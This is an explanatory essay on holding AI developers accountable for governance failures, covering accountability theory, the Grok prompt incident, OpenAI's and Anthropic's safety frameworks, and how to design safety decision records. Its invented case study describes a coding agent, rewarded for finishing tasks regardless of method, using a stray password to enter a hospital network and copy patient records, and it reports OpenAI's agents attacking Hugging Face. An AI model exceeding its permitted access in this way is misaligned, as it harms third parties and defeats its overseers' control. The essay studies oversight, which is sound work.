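# Can AI developers be held accountable for governance failures, and which records would show who was responsible?

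## How accountability differs from transparency

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI build large AI models and decide how much risk to accept from them. Their staff choose which tests a model must pass, who may edit the instructions it runs on, and whether a bad test result should delay a launch. When something goes wrong, the cause may be a technical fault, but it may also be that nobody was responsible for checking, or that somebody checked and objected but was overruled without good reason. The last two are governance failures, which are breakdowns in how a company assigns, makes, checks or enforces its decisions.

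Transparency means making information available to others, whether or not they can do anything with it. Accountability is a relationship in which one person or body answers to another, so a company can publish a great deal without being accountable to anyone.

### What accountability consists of

Many writers on AI use a definition of accountability from public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), in which Mark Bovens examined whether European Union institutions answered to anyone, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be one official or an organisation. The forum is whoever the actor answers to, such as a board, a regulator, a court, a parliament or even a journalist.

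Each part does some work, and the easiest way to see it is to take the parts away.

When there is no forum, a company may publish a long explanation of what went wrong, but no reader is responsible for checking it against the evidence and raising objections. Bovens classes such explanations as information for the general public or, at worst, propaganda.

Without a duty to explain itself, a company chooses when to do so and what to cover. For Bovens, this duty can come from a statute, but it can also be informal or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. An AI developer that invites auditors in would therefore have such a duty for as long as it feels bound by the invitation. It could abandon that commitment more easily than a company could disregard a court order.

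Accountability requires a company to justify its conduct to a forum that can question it and pass judgement. A log may show that a safety filter went off at noon, but the forum also needs to know why. If the forum cannot ask questions, the company decides what to leave out, and its account can be true throughout and still omit the one warning that mattered. A forum that cannot pass judgement may have a good record of what was said, but it cannot make a finding.

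Scholars argue most about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens disagrees, because without possible sanctions the actor is merely supplying information. He requires only that sanctions be possible, so a board that hears a convincing explanation from its chief executive and imposes no sanction has still held that person to account. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office may expose waste, leading parliament to press the minister and the minister to press the agency. Consequences can also be informal. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, faced two courts after allegations of nepotism and corruption, and Bovens also counts the damage to her public image and career as a consequence.

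The definition is rather generous because it counts bad press. But bad press alone would not make a company accountable, because the definition also requires the other parts, including the duty to answer.

Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision, while accountability also requires consequences. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to AI companies. They want every consequential decision to have a named owner and a written record, but they concede that the record alone gives only answerability: "If the record can change nothing, the name is decoration."

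The same paper discusses the commitments that Anthropic and then OpenAI made in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the access an employee has. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that such an evaluator can look and warn but cannot stop anything. They want a supervisor with independent funding and the authority to halt certain actions. Bovens's test is easier to pass because he treats a veto as one possible consequence among several. An evaluator without a veto could still belong to an accountability relation, provided that a board or a regulator can act on the findings. If nobody can, the evaluator's access provides transparency without accountability.

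### Why disclosure often changes nothing

In *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* (2007), Jonathan Fox doubts the common hope that once people can see a problem, somebody will fix it. Transparency works through shame, so it may not work on people who feel none.

Fox divides transparency into clear and opaque, and accountability into soft and hard. Clear transparency provides reliable information about how an institution performs and which officials are responsible for what. Transparency is opaque when the institution releases information in name only, or when the information turns out to be unreliable. Soft accountability, which is close to answerability, means the organisation must answer for its actions. Accountability is hard when somebody can also impose sanctions or demand compensation. Fox suggests asking which kind of transparency leads to which kind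 of accountability, and under what conditions.

A model card, which sets out a model's key details, can be entirely accurate and still omit who approved the release. In Fox's terms, the card would be clear about the model but opaque about the company.

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, list ten limits of transparency as a way of governing algorithms. The most serious for accountability is that transparency can be disconnected from power. If no institution can process the information and act on it, publicity may only make people more cynical. Their example is the trade in personal data, which has so far withstood calls for openness, partly because data often can't be traced to its source once it has entered the market.

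Too much disclosure can also hide information. Ananny and Crawford describe an organisation that responds to a request for its records by printing all of them, hundreds of reams of paper, so that anyone looking for the incriminating page must search through everything. Public disclosure also leaves individuals to find and interpret the information, and few people have the time or training to do that for an AI company's test results.

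Openness can also discourage candour. An engineer who expects her doubts to appear in a newspaper may decide not to write them down. For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners about the records organisations keep on algorithmic systems, and found evidence of employees resisting record-keeping introduced by accountability rules. This is a reason to choose carefully who can read the records. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a supervisor read the whole record while the public gets a summary, with objectors' names withheld so that junior staff can object safely. This arrangement would make the company more accountable, even though the public would see less.

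Disclosure is not enough for accountability, but none of these writers has shown that accountability can work without it. Bovens calls open government and freedom of information very important prerequisites, since a forum with no information has nothing to ask about.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

A forum that has the information and asks who was responsible could mean at least four things by "responsible." Causal responsibility belongs to anyone whose act or omission contributed to the outcome. Role responsibility belongs to the person whose job it was to prevent the outcome. Moral responsibility belongs to whoever deserves blame, and legal responsibility belongs to whoever must pay or face punishment under the law.

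Causing a failure, having the duty to prevent it, deserving moral blame for it and being legally liable for it can fall on different people. Imagine a developer that releases a chatbot with its safety filter switched off. An engineer ran the release script that left the filter off. Her checklist listed the filter as working, and she had no reason to doubt it, so she caused the failure without doing anything wrong. The head of safety was in hospital that week but still had the duty to approve every release. A product manager had seen that the checklist was wrong and kept quiet to protect the launch date, so the manager bears most of the moral blame. When a customer sues, the company pays, because the customer's contract is with the company.

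The distinctions are not perfectly clear, because the manager's silence was also a cause, and the head of safety may deserve some blame if he never arranged for a deputy. But an investigator who asks only "who did it?" will name the engineer.

### The problem of many hands

That example has three employees, but a real release may involve hundreds. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called the resulting difficulty the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he observed that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to assign moral responsibility to any of them. Bovens also notes that committee members inherit rules they did not write, add some of their own, and often leave before anyone finds out that the rules worked badly.

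Bovens sets out four ways for a forum to respond:

1. It can treat the organisation as the actor. Courts and regulators often do this, because it spares them from working out which employee did what.
2. It can start at the top and let the most senior person take the blame, as ministers do in parliamentary systems.
3. It can hold any member answerable for the whole. This is quick and mostly unfair. In the frauds at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, it would have put a statistician who was just processing data on a level with the director who ordered the secret accounts.
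4. It can judge each person by his or her own contribution, which Bovens considers morally far more adequate. It is also the most work.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues against holding only the organisation or only individuals responsible. The organisation has the greatest capacity to pay compensation and reform itself. But a forum that blames only the organisation treats everyone inside it as equally guilty or equally excused, whatever they did. If it blames only individuals, it may punish people who could not have prevented the harm, or let a leader "take responsibility" without facing any consequences.

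Thompson thinks investigators give up too early on holding individuals responsible. His test for individual responsibility requires that the person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome, and that the person did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Most familiar excuses are denials of one of these conditions.

People who say "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" are denying that they caused the outcome. Thompson replies that if this excuse works for one employee, it works for all of them, and nobody is responsible for something that people plainly did. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. Describing the outcome narrowly also helps. It is hard to hold one person responsible for all the environmental damage from the Gulf oil spill, but much easier to find out who skipped the usual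 precautions when drilling the well.

"I didn't know" is not a valid excuse when the ignorance was deliberate or negligent. Executives can't excuse themselves by saying they didn't foresee the exact mistake if mistakes of that kind were probable, as when staff have strong incentives to finish quickly. "I had no choice" usually means that the choices were unpleasant, so the investigator should find out what the alternatives were.

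Thompson accepts, however, that all the individual faults together can still fall short of the size of the disaster. He assigns responsibility for the remainder to the people who designed the organisation, or who had the knowledge and power to repair a flawed process but didn't. Since those people may also be numerous or long gone, he wants someone appointed to oversee the structure from now on, so that it will be clear whom to blame next time. The overseer should be both independent and knowledgeable, which is hard to achieve because knowledge of an organisation tends to come from friends inside it.

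Forums sometimes decline to name anyone responsible. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 interviewed hundreds of people and wrote 567 pages, but stated that its aim was to give a full account and draw lessons from it, not to assign individual blame. Thompson finds this puzzling, since a full account would seem to include who did what. One of the co-chairs later gave a more practical reason: a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. That may well be true. A forum can therefore have excellent access to documents and witnesses and still leave the question of personal responsibility unresolved.

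### Grok's "unauthorized modification"

An incident at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, illustrates these distinctions. On 14 May 2025, its chatbot Grok, which answers users on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One of the questions was about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

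xAI did give an explanation. It posted on X that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before any user's question. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated the company's policies. The statement, as reproduced in the AI Incident Database, also mentions a "thorough investigation". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that whoever made the edit had got around the existing review process.

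xAI disclosed a time, a mechanism and a failed control, but it named nobody. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) noted that the company did not disclose who was responsible, and DeepLearning.AI's *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* added that it did not disclose how the model had been changed either. Grok gave users its own version of the instruction, but chatbots are unreliable sources on their own prompts.

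Anyone on X could question this account, and reporters did. But a post on a social network creates no duty to reply. Readers could not see the edit history or talk to the person who made the edit, so they could not tell whether the "thorough investigation" had been thorough.

According to coverage at the time, xAI then chose its own corrective measures. It restored the old prompt, promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, added checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and announced a round-the-clock monitoring team. Publishing the prompts improves transparency because outsiders can read the instructions and comment on changes, provided that the published text is the one in use. However, outsiders still would not know who wrote or approved a change.

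The word "unauthorized" also deserves some suspicion. It puts the fault on one unnamed person who broke the rules and presumably caused the failure, but it leaves out whoever was in charge of a review process that a single person could get around. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, xAI had already blamed an incident in February on an unauthorized prompt change by a former OpenAI employee. By Thompson's standard, the people responsible for the review process could hardly claim in May that they had no reason to expect another. In its public explanation, xAI did not say whether they had tried to repair the process after February, or who had decided what.

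### The order of an investigation

The political scientist Johan Olsen, whom *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes, puts establishing the facts and assigning causality and responsibility first, then standards for judging the conduct and the reasons given for it, and then sanctions. The order matters. An investigator who starts from the harm and looks for a culprit will tend to find whoever touched the system last. For a safety decision at an AI developer, the work runs as follows:

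1. Find the decision that failed, described as narrowly as possible, and the person who had authority over it. In the Grok case this means the edit itself, and separately the decision to run a review process that could not stop it.
2. Judge the record of that decision: whether anyone wrote down the evidence, the objections and the reasons at the time.
3. Check whether anyone has altered the record since, or left things out of it.
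4. Obtain what is missing. An outsider may need legal powers or a cooperative insider from the very first step, but the gaps found so far show what to ask for.
5. Draw conclusions about responsibility, keeping cause, role, blame and legal liability apart. Rosenbacke and colleagues add a sensible rule here, which is to judge the decision by what people knew when they took it, since a reasonable decision can turn out badly and a reckless one can turn out fine.
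6. Attach consequences to the company, to named people, or to both, through a body that has the power to impose them.

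## Finding the decision that failed and who had authority over it

An investigator usually starts with a harm and a log of what the model did just before it, such as a command it ran. That technical event followed from choices people made. Somebody gave the model access to the system, somebody decided what to test, and somebody may have ignored a warning. The investigator has to trace the event back to those choices and find out who made them.

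### Working back from the harm

In an invented case, a developer sells a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software with little supervision. On 30 March, during a routine job for a customer, the agent finds a password in an old file, uses it to enter a hospital's network, and copies patient records.

The investigator writes down the last event before the harm and asks what somebody at the developer could have done to prevent it, and when they last had the chance. Then she asks the same about the event before that. She ends up with a list that runs backwards in time:

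1. **A decision not to act.** On 20 March another customer complained that the agent had used a password nobody had given it. A support manager read the complaint and left it for the monthly review.
2. **Release.** On 9 March the company put the agent on sale.
3. **Classification of an incident.** In January the agent had used a stray password on the developer's own systems. The engineer on call filed this as a bug, so the safety staff never heard of it.
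4. **Internal use.** In December the head of engineering let staff run the agent on company systems with an ordinary employee's permissions.
5. **Evaluation design.** In November the testing lead chose tests that lasted an hour, on clean machines with no stray passwords to find.
6. **Training.** In the summer a research lead chose to reward the agent for finishing its tasks, with no penalty for how it got there.

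She could trace the decisions further back, for example to whoever hired the research lead. Based on Thompson's conditions for individual responsibility, she could reasonably stop when she reaches a decision where a different choice would probably not have changed the outcome, or where nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm.

Decisions not to act are the hardest to find, because people rarely write down that they did nothing. Rules with deadlines make them easier to find. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI tightened its monitoring afterwards. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If the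 activity is still running after that, an investigator knows when somebody should have acted but may not know who, because three teams receive the alert and each could assume that another will stop the run.

### Five roles in one decision

For each choice on the list, the investigator should identify who supplied evidence, who advised, who decided, who could veto the decision and who oversaw it. Someone with a veto can block a decision before it takes effect, while an overseer often learns of it later and may not be able to undo it. An adviser whom the boss overruled is much less accountable than a colleague who could have blocked the release but let it through.

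In the invented case the roles look like this:

| Decision | Supplied evidence | Advised | Decided | Could veto | Oversaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for finishing tasks | Research staff | Nobody | Research lead | Nobody | Head of research |
| One-hour tests | Testing team | Safety committee | Testing lead | Nobody | Head of safety |
| Internal use | Testing team | Security team | Head of engineering | Head of security | Chief executive |
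| January incident filed as a bug | Engineer on call | Nobody | Engineer on call | Nobody | Nobody |
| Release | Testing lead | Safety committee | Unclear | Unclear | Board committee |
| March complaint left waiting | Customer | Nobody | Support manager | Nobody | Head of support |

A committee and a board were involved in the release decision, but in January one tired engineer supplied the evidence and decided not to label the password problem a safety incident, and nobody checked. If the engineer had used that label, the committee would have known about the passwords before advising on the release. Much of the responsibility for this failure probably lies with whoever designed a process in which one person's label could keep a warning from everyone else.

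Real companies also write down their decision rights most fully for release.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy on risks of severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before a release, staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report. If the model is dangerous enough to need special protections, they describe these in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across the company, reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a person he designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to release the model and which remaining risks to accept. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

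The SAG has no veto. OpenAI states that its leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The leadership also picks the chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed, and appoints the members for one-year terms, so members owe their seats to the leadership they advise.

The SAG does have some authority of its own. It approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a model could cause severe harm, and decides whether the framework covers doubtful cases. If OpenAI released a model without the framework's checks because the SAG had ruled it out of scope, the investigator should start with the SAG's chair.

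It is less clear who has authority over classification. The framework has two danger levels, High and Critical, and the SAG can "determine" that a model has reached one of them. But since the leadership makes "all final decisions", it is unclear whether a chief executive who disagreed would be overruling a finding or just declining advice. The question is already a practical one, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of 1 September 2026, designated the company's model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI words the finding as "We now believe", which doesn't identify who made it.

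The records of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) should help, because OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to document the reports the group receives, the group's decision and its reasoning. OpenAI does not similarly promise to keep an internal record of the chief executive's own reasons, although it says it will publish the company's reasoning for major releases.

The framework gives less detail on the other decisions in the list. It covers an agent that only OpenAI's staff use, if the agent is a substantial advance on earlier systems. It assigns the design of tests to "our team". It doesn't name anyone as responsible for ordinary training choices, such as what to reward.

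OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, refers to a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan with procedures for deciding whether an event counts as an incident and how severe it is. An investigator should ask for that plan and for the written justification that OpenAI says it prepares when it accepts a model's risks. The justification is useful because it includes the foreseeable conditions under which it might stop holding. If one of those conditions occurred and nobody reopened the decision, she has found a decision not to act.

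### Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), approval centres on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months and can cover several models. Anthropic's experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it and make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that depend on that assessment.

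The two people who make the decision then send the report, their decisions and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with a say in choosing directors. These overseers therefore usually learn of a decision only after the two have made it.

The one exception is when a marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, in which case both the board and the Trust must approve the report. In such an analysis, Anthropic argues that its model adds little danger because other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. OpenAI has a comparable clause, which lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. The clause requires no special approval from the board, so Anthropic's check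 is stronger, at least on paper.

Its weakness is that Anthropic does not state who judges whether the argument played a major role, and therefore whether the approval requirement applies. Anthropic does make the RSO responsible for "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so the RSO may decide whether their own decision needs anyone else's approval.

The procedure also provides no way to settle a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. The RSO's duties include approving relevant development and release decisions, which suggests that a refusal would block them, but the policy never calls this a veto. It doesn't mention any power of the board to reverse an approved decision either. The board presumably has this power, as most boards do over their executives, but an investigator would have to find it in the company's constitutional documents.

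One person, the RSO, proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and oversees how staff carry it out. Anthropic offsets this by letting more people see the work. At least 200 employees see the unredacted final report, and roughly once a year an outside firm checks whether the company followed its own procedures. According to Anthropic's (2026) change log, since version 3.2 the Trust has been able to request an external review and has had to approve the reviewers. All of these people can raise concerns, but only the Trust can block a decision, and only when marginal risk plays a major role, because the decision then requires the Trust's approval.

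Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not state who has to approve the analysis. If it begins using certain powerful models internally between reports, the next report must discuss how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Because Anthropic writes this account afterwards, an investigator should also ask for records made at the time of the decision.

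### The two companies compared

The table shows who holds each role when a company decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. "Unstated" means the policy itself does not settle the point.

| Role | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies evidence | Unstated: staff compile the reports, but the policy names no team | Internal subject-matter experts |
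| Advises or recommends | SAG, which may consult outside experts | Staff who comment on the draft, and usually trusted outsiders |
| Decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and RSO |
| Must also agree | Nobody | Board and Trust, but only if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Can reverse the decision | Board | Unstated |
| Oversees | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Board and Trust |
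| Settles a disagreement over a model's danger level | Unstated: SAG determines, leadership has the last word | Unstated if the chief executive and RSO differ |
| Records a handover of authority | Unstated: no set form for designating a deputy | Unstated |

Other documents may fill some of the gaps in OpenAI's column. An investigator should next read the section of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* called "Allocation of responsibility for risk management". Laws can also require a company to allocate these responsibilities.

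The same eight questions apply to Google DeepMind's policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists the framework as version 3.0 in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The comparison also lists Anthropic's policy as version 2.2, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, so it is safer to take the framework's text and date from Google DeepMind.

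A decision has to be judged against the version of the developer's safety framework in force that day. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting it. OpenAI had said in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Anyone looking into the Astra designation would therefore first have to establish which rules applied on 1 September.

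### When authority moves

People change jobs more often than companies change their policies. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the newspaper said responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk had gone to senior staff in existing teams.

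OpenAI denied the Financial Times story, with a spokesperson telling TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when TNW updated its own on 18 August. Both sides seem to agree that separate people lead on separate risks, but they disagree about whether those people still make up a team.

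Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the SAG assesses a model and the chief executive or his deputy has the final say, whatever happens to any other team. The framework therefore does not support TNW's claim that under the old structure "a named team owned that call", meaning the judgement that a model had reached a critical threshold. The reorganisation probably changed the supply of evidence. In an early version of the framework, OpenAI assigned several jobs to the Preparedness team by name, such as running safety drills and helping to coordinate outside audits. The 2025 text does not specify which team writes the reports that reach the SAG, so the company could rearrange the work without changing its policy.

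The change still affects whom an investigator would question. If a report left out a bad cyber result, she would once have gone to the head of Preparedness. Now she might need the cyber lead, Jain, or whoever combined the separate findings. TNW also sets out a reasonable case for the newer arrangement. Analysts who sit beside the engineers may understand the models better, and people can file warnings with a central team and then forget them.

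On 7 August, about a week after the reported change, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. TNW notes that the company has not said who made that decision. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had also left. Under the framework, the SAG works "in partnership with the safety organization leader", a title that does not exactly match Heidecke's or Jain's. An investigator would need dated appointment records to know who held that role in the first week of August.

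A fair rule for such cases is that the old owner is responsible for decisions made before the handover and the new owner for those made after it. The new owner is also responsible for leaving a bad decision in place after having a reasonable chance to review it. If a warning got lost between the two, the executive who ordered the reorganisation should have to explain why nobody was assigned to receive it. A dated handover note, signed by both owners and listing the open warnings, the unfinished tests and the decisions that now belong to the new owner, would settle most of these questions. An organisation chart is a poor substitute because it shows who reports to whom but not who may decide what.

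### A release decision, worked through

The developer that released the coding agent on 9 March has arrangements like OpenAI's: a safety committee advises, the chief executive or his deputy decides, and a board committee oversees.

On 2 March the testing lead reports that the agent passed, and notes that the tests lasted only an hour. On 4 March the safety committee recommends release "subject to" a week-long test. On 5 March the chief executive, who is about to travel, emails the chief operating officer: "Please handle the launch." The chief operating officer releases the agent on 9 March, while the week-long test is still running. The next day the board committee receives a slide that reads "Safety review complete".

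After the hospital break-in, the safety committee says its condition was binding. The chief operating officer says the condition was only advice, and that she was handling logistics for a decision the chief executive had already made. The chief executive says he had handed the decision to her. The board committee says nobody told it about any condition.

The safety committee's charter, as it stood on 4 March, determines whether the condition was binding. If executives may act without the committee, as they may at OpenAI, the condition was advice. The chief operating officer could then lawfully ignore it, but whoever made the decision accepted the risk of doing so. If the charter requires the committee's agreement, she released the agent without authority.

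The email leaves unclear who the decision owner was, because "handle the launch" could mean accepting the risk or booking the press conference. The investigator needs a written delegation, dated before 9 March, that states which decisions it covers. Without one, the chief executive remains the decision owner, because the rules gave him the decision and he cannot show that he delegated it. The chief operating officer is still accountable for the early release, because she went ahead while the test was running.

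How much blame the chief operating officer deserves depends on what she knew. The version of the recommendation attached to her approval would show whether she saw the words "subject to". If an assistant had shortened the advice to "committee recommends release", the investigator should talk to the assistant, and then ask the chief operating officer why she approved a launch based on one line.

The board committee's papers and minutes will show whether it saw anything beyond the slide. It had the power to ask for the full report, so its failure to ask does little to excuse its ignorance. But the slide arrived a day after the release, so the most anyone on the board could have done was withdraw the agent in the three weeks before the break-in. The committee's terms of reference would show whether it could have done that itself. OpenAI's framework lets the board reverse decisions and gives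 the committee the right to review them and demand reports. If the invented company follows the same pattern, the committee failed by neither asking for the report nor taking the matter to the full board.

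## What a safety decision record must contain

A safety decision record is a document, made at the time of the decision, that states the decision, its owner, the evidence, the objections and the reasons. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that risk-management standards already require companies to record the results of their risk assessments. A decision record also covers what people did with those results. In the coding agent case, the company had its test results, but no document stated who accepted the risk of releasing the agent before the week-long test ended, or why. The investigator had an email, a slide and conflicting accounts from several people.

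Two proposals from 2026 describe such records in detail. Rosenbacke and colleagues begin with the people who decide, while Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, begin with the software. Neither group reports testing its proposal at an AI company.

### A record built around the people who decide

Rosenbacke and colleagues want the company to write the record before it acts on the decision. The record has five parts:

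1. who supplied the evidence
2. who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said
3. who decided
4. whether anyone could still stop the decision and undo it
5. what happened afterwards

How careful the company should have been depends partly on whether it could undo the decision. If an agent runs on the company's own servers, the company can withdraw it within hours. But once the company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can copy them, and nobody can recall the copies.

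The full version is for the independent supervisor, and the public summary covers only who owned the decision, whether anybody challenged it, and what happened. The company must give a reason and a time limit for anything it withholds, and it may never hide that a record exists. The supervisor has only been proposed, so a company that adopted the record today would keep the full version in its own files.

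Rosenbacke and colleagues also want the rule to cover much more than releases, since hundreds of earlier decisions may have made a release inevitable. Their examples include which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. This broader rule would have covered the January incident in the invented case, but only if the on-call engineer had recognised that labelling it a "bug" was a decision.

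### A log of approvals beside technical events

Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To find out what went wrong, the bank needs to know which version was running, what instructions it had, and who approved it. At many companies that information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads.

Their solution is an audit trail, a single chronological record that links technical events to human decisions. Software adds an entry whenever someone starts a training run, completes an evaluation, deploys a version or changes its settings. People add three other kinds of entry:

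- An **approval** allows something to go ahead, such as using a dataset, deploying a model or offering it to more users.
- A **risk waiver** permits a departure from a standard control, with limits of time or scope.
- An **attestation** is a person's statement that something is true, for example that an evaluation is complete.

Each of these records includes the decision owner, the rationale or statement, and the model, dataset or deployment it applies to. It also includes any constraints, such as permitted countries or user groups, and references to supporting documents such as risk assessments.

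Every entry in the trail, human or automatic, has the same core fields: an entry number, the time, the system, the actor, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and a space for details. Each entry also includes a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the data) and the previous entry's hash, which makes later tampering detectable. A digital signature is optional.

The identifiers let an investigator check whether customers received the version that was approved. The five-part record has no such link to the technical evidence. The audit trail, however, has no entry type for objections. Someone could type an objection into the details, but an approval can have every field filled in without showing that anyone disagreed. A company would do well to combine the two designs.

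Ojewale and colleagues have built a small open-source software library that implements part of their design. It attaches to a common training tool and records training and evaluation as they happen. A separate program prompts a person for the owner, rationale and scope of an approval, waiver or attestation and writes the answers to the same log, which another function checks for alterations. The sample log comes from the library's own example components, so it shows that the software can combine automatic and human entries, but not that busy managers would give honest reasons.

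Rosenbacke and colleagues offer arguments and historical parallels. They disclose that three of them work on tools for this kind of decision review, which is a reason to want independent tests.

### One release, recorded well and badly

In a variation on the 9 March release, the chief executive delegates the decision properly and the week-long test produces an awkward result before the launch. The table compares a complete record of these events, which combines the two designs, with a deficient one.

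| Entry | Complete record | Deficient record |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Release version 1.2 of the coding agent to 50 business customers on 9 March | "Coding agent approved for launch" |
| Time of writing | Opened 4 March; decision entered 6 March, 16:40 | 10 March |
| Decision owner | Chief operating officer, under a written delegation of 5 March that covers accepting the agent's risks | "Launch team" |
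| Evidence | Testing lead, 2 March: the agent passed every one-hour test. Testing lead, 6 March: on day two of the week-long test, the agent twice used an old password it had found. Cause unknown. Test ends 12 March | "Safety tests passed. Extended testing ongoing" |
| Objection | Security engineer, 6 March, 10:15: customers' machines are full of old passwords. Wait until somebody can explain this | "Concerns were raised and discussed" |
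| Answer | Chief operating officer, 6 March, 16:30: overridden. The testers planted those passwords, and customers' machines will hold fewer. The agent must ask the customer before it uses any password | None |
| Waiver | Sets aside the safety committee's condition that the week-long test finish first. Covers 50 customers. Expires 16 March | None |
| Can anyone stop or undo it? | The head of engineering can switch the agent off within an hour. Nobody can retrieve data it has copied elsewhere | "Yes" |
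| Afterwards | 9 March: version 1.2 goes live. 12 March: test ends with nine uses of old passwords, still unexplained. 20 March: a customer complains about a password. 30 March: hospital break-in | Blank |

Almost everything in the deficient record is true, and whoever wrote it could defend each phrase. The investigator can even learn from the words "extended testing ongoing" that she should ask for the results of a longer test. But she can't tell who decided. The "concerns" could have been about passwords or the price. Somebody wrote the entry a day after the launch, so there may have been no concerns until then.

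The complete record shows that the chief operating officer was responsible for the decision and knew about the passwords three days before the launch. It also settles whether the committee's condition was binding or advisory, because she acknowledged the condition and set it aside in writing.

The investigator can then test the chief operating officer's reasons, including whether customers' machines did hold fewer old passwords. The settings in the audit trail should show whether version 1.2 went live with the instruction to ask the customer first. If the engineers never switched that instruction on, they will have to explain why, and the chief operating officer will have a better defence.

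The most damaging date is probably 16 March, when the waiver expired. The test had ended badly four days earlier, and nobody renewed the waiver or withdrew the agent. Leaving the agent on sale for two weeks after that is much harder to defend than first releasing it to 50 customers with an off switch and a deadline, which might have been a reasonable risk. An investigator working from the deficient record would miss the expired waiver and spend her time arguing about the launch.

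Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a reviewer ask whether the people involved disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and refrained from retaliating against the critic. The complete record helps answer the first three questions, but the investigator would need the security engineer's later pay and promotion history to answer the fourth. She would also need other evidence to establish what caused the break-in because, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, an audit trail gives the order of events without proving that one led to another.

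### Objecting before the decision, and answering in writing

An objection can change a decision only if someone raises it before the decision is made. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn of companies that log a genuine challenge after the fact, so that the record shows somebody listened but not that the challenge could have affected the decision. In the example, the security engineer objected six hours before the chief operating officer decided. If he had first mentioned the passwords on 10 March, she could fairly reply that she had no chance to consider his point before deciding.

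People also misremember their doubts once they know the outcome. After a break-in, those who felt slightly uneasy in early March will remember having opposed the launch, but if it had succeeded, they would have forgotten their unease. If objections are recorded with dates, the engineer can show that he spoke up when his boss claims he didn't. The boss can also show that colleagues who claim in April to have opposed the launch recorded no objection at the time.

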